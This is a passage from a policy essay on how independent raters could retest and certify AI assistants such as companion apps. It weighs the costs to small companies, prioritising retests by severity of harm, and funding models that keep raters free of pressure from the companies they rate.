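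Retests also cost a small company more per user. If a year of testing costs $50,000, a company with 10,000 users pays $5 per user, while one with 100 million users pays a twentieth of a cent. Requiring the same retests of every company could drive out small developers and leave the market to the largest companies, including those whose assistants have already received bad ratings.

Exempting small companies would be a mistake, though. A companion app with 10,000 lonely teenagers can do more harm than a calculator app with 10 million users. Srivastava's monitoring rules set priorities mainly by how severe the possible harm is, how strong the safeguards are and how current the evidence is. A rater could prioritize retests the same way. A small spelling tutor that can't hold an open conversation might need only a questionnaire and an occasional check, while a companion app would need full tests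 however few users it has.

A small company could also lower its costs by narrowing its product. If its assistant only discusses algebra and has no memory, the rater has far less to test. Public money or a levy on the largest companies could pay for the remaining tests of small products with severe risks.

Whoever pays the rater may influence its decisions, especially when the rater has to refuse a renewal. A certifier that charges the companies it certifies, as TRUSTe did, loses a customer each time it withdraws a seal. Srivastava's scale of independence runs from a team that assesses its own product to an outside party with no commercial stake in the outcome. An FDA-style plan relies on the manufacturer's own team for later tests, which is the lowest level on that scale, although the FDA sets the tests and pass marks beforehand.

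The Youth AI Safety Institute is harder to place on this scale because some of its funders have ties to the assistants it rates. Bruce Reed, who leads it, told Hendrix that "the companies have no say in the tests and the results", and that companies whose products it rates yell at it all the time. But a funder can still apply pressure by not renewing its grant, even if it never interferes in a particular rating.

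Companies could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the raters and pay them a fixed fee from it. A rater would then earn the same whether it renewed a label or withdrew it. The public body could also retest a random sample of products to catch careless raters, and publish how often each rater refuses renewal. A very low refusal rate might mean that the products are good or that the rater is lenient, and the retests would show which.
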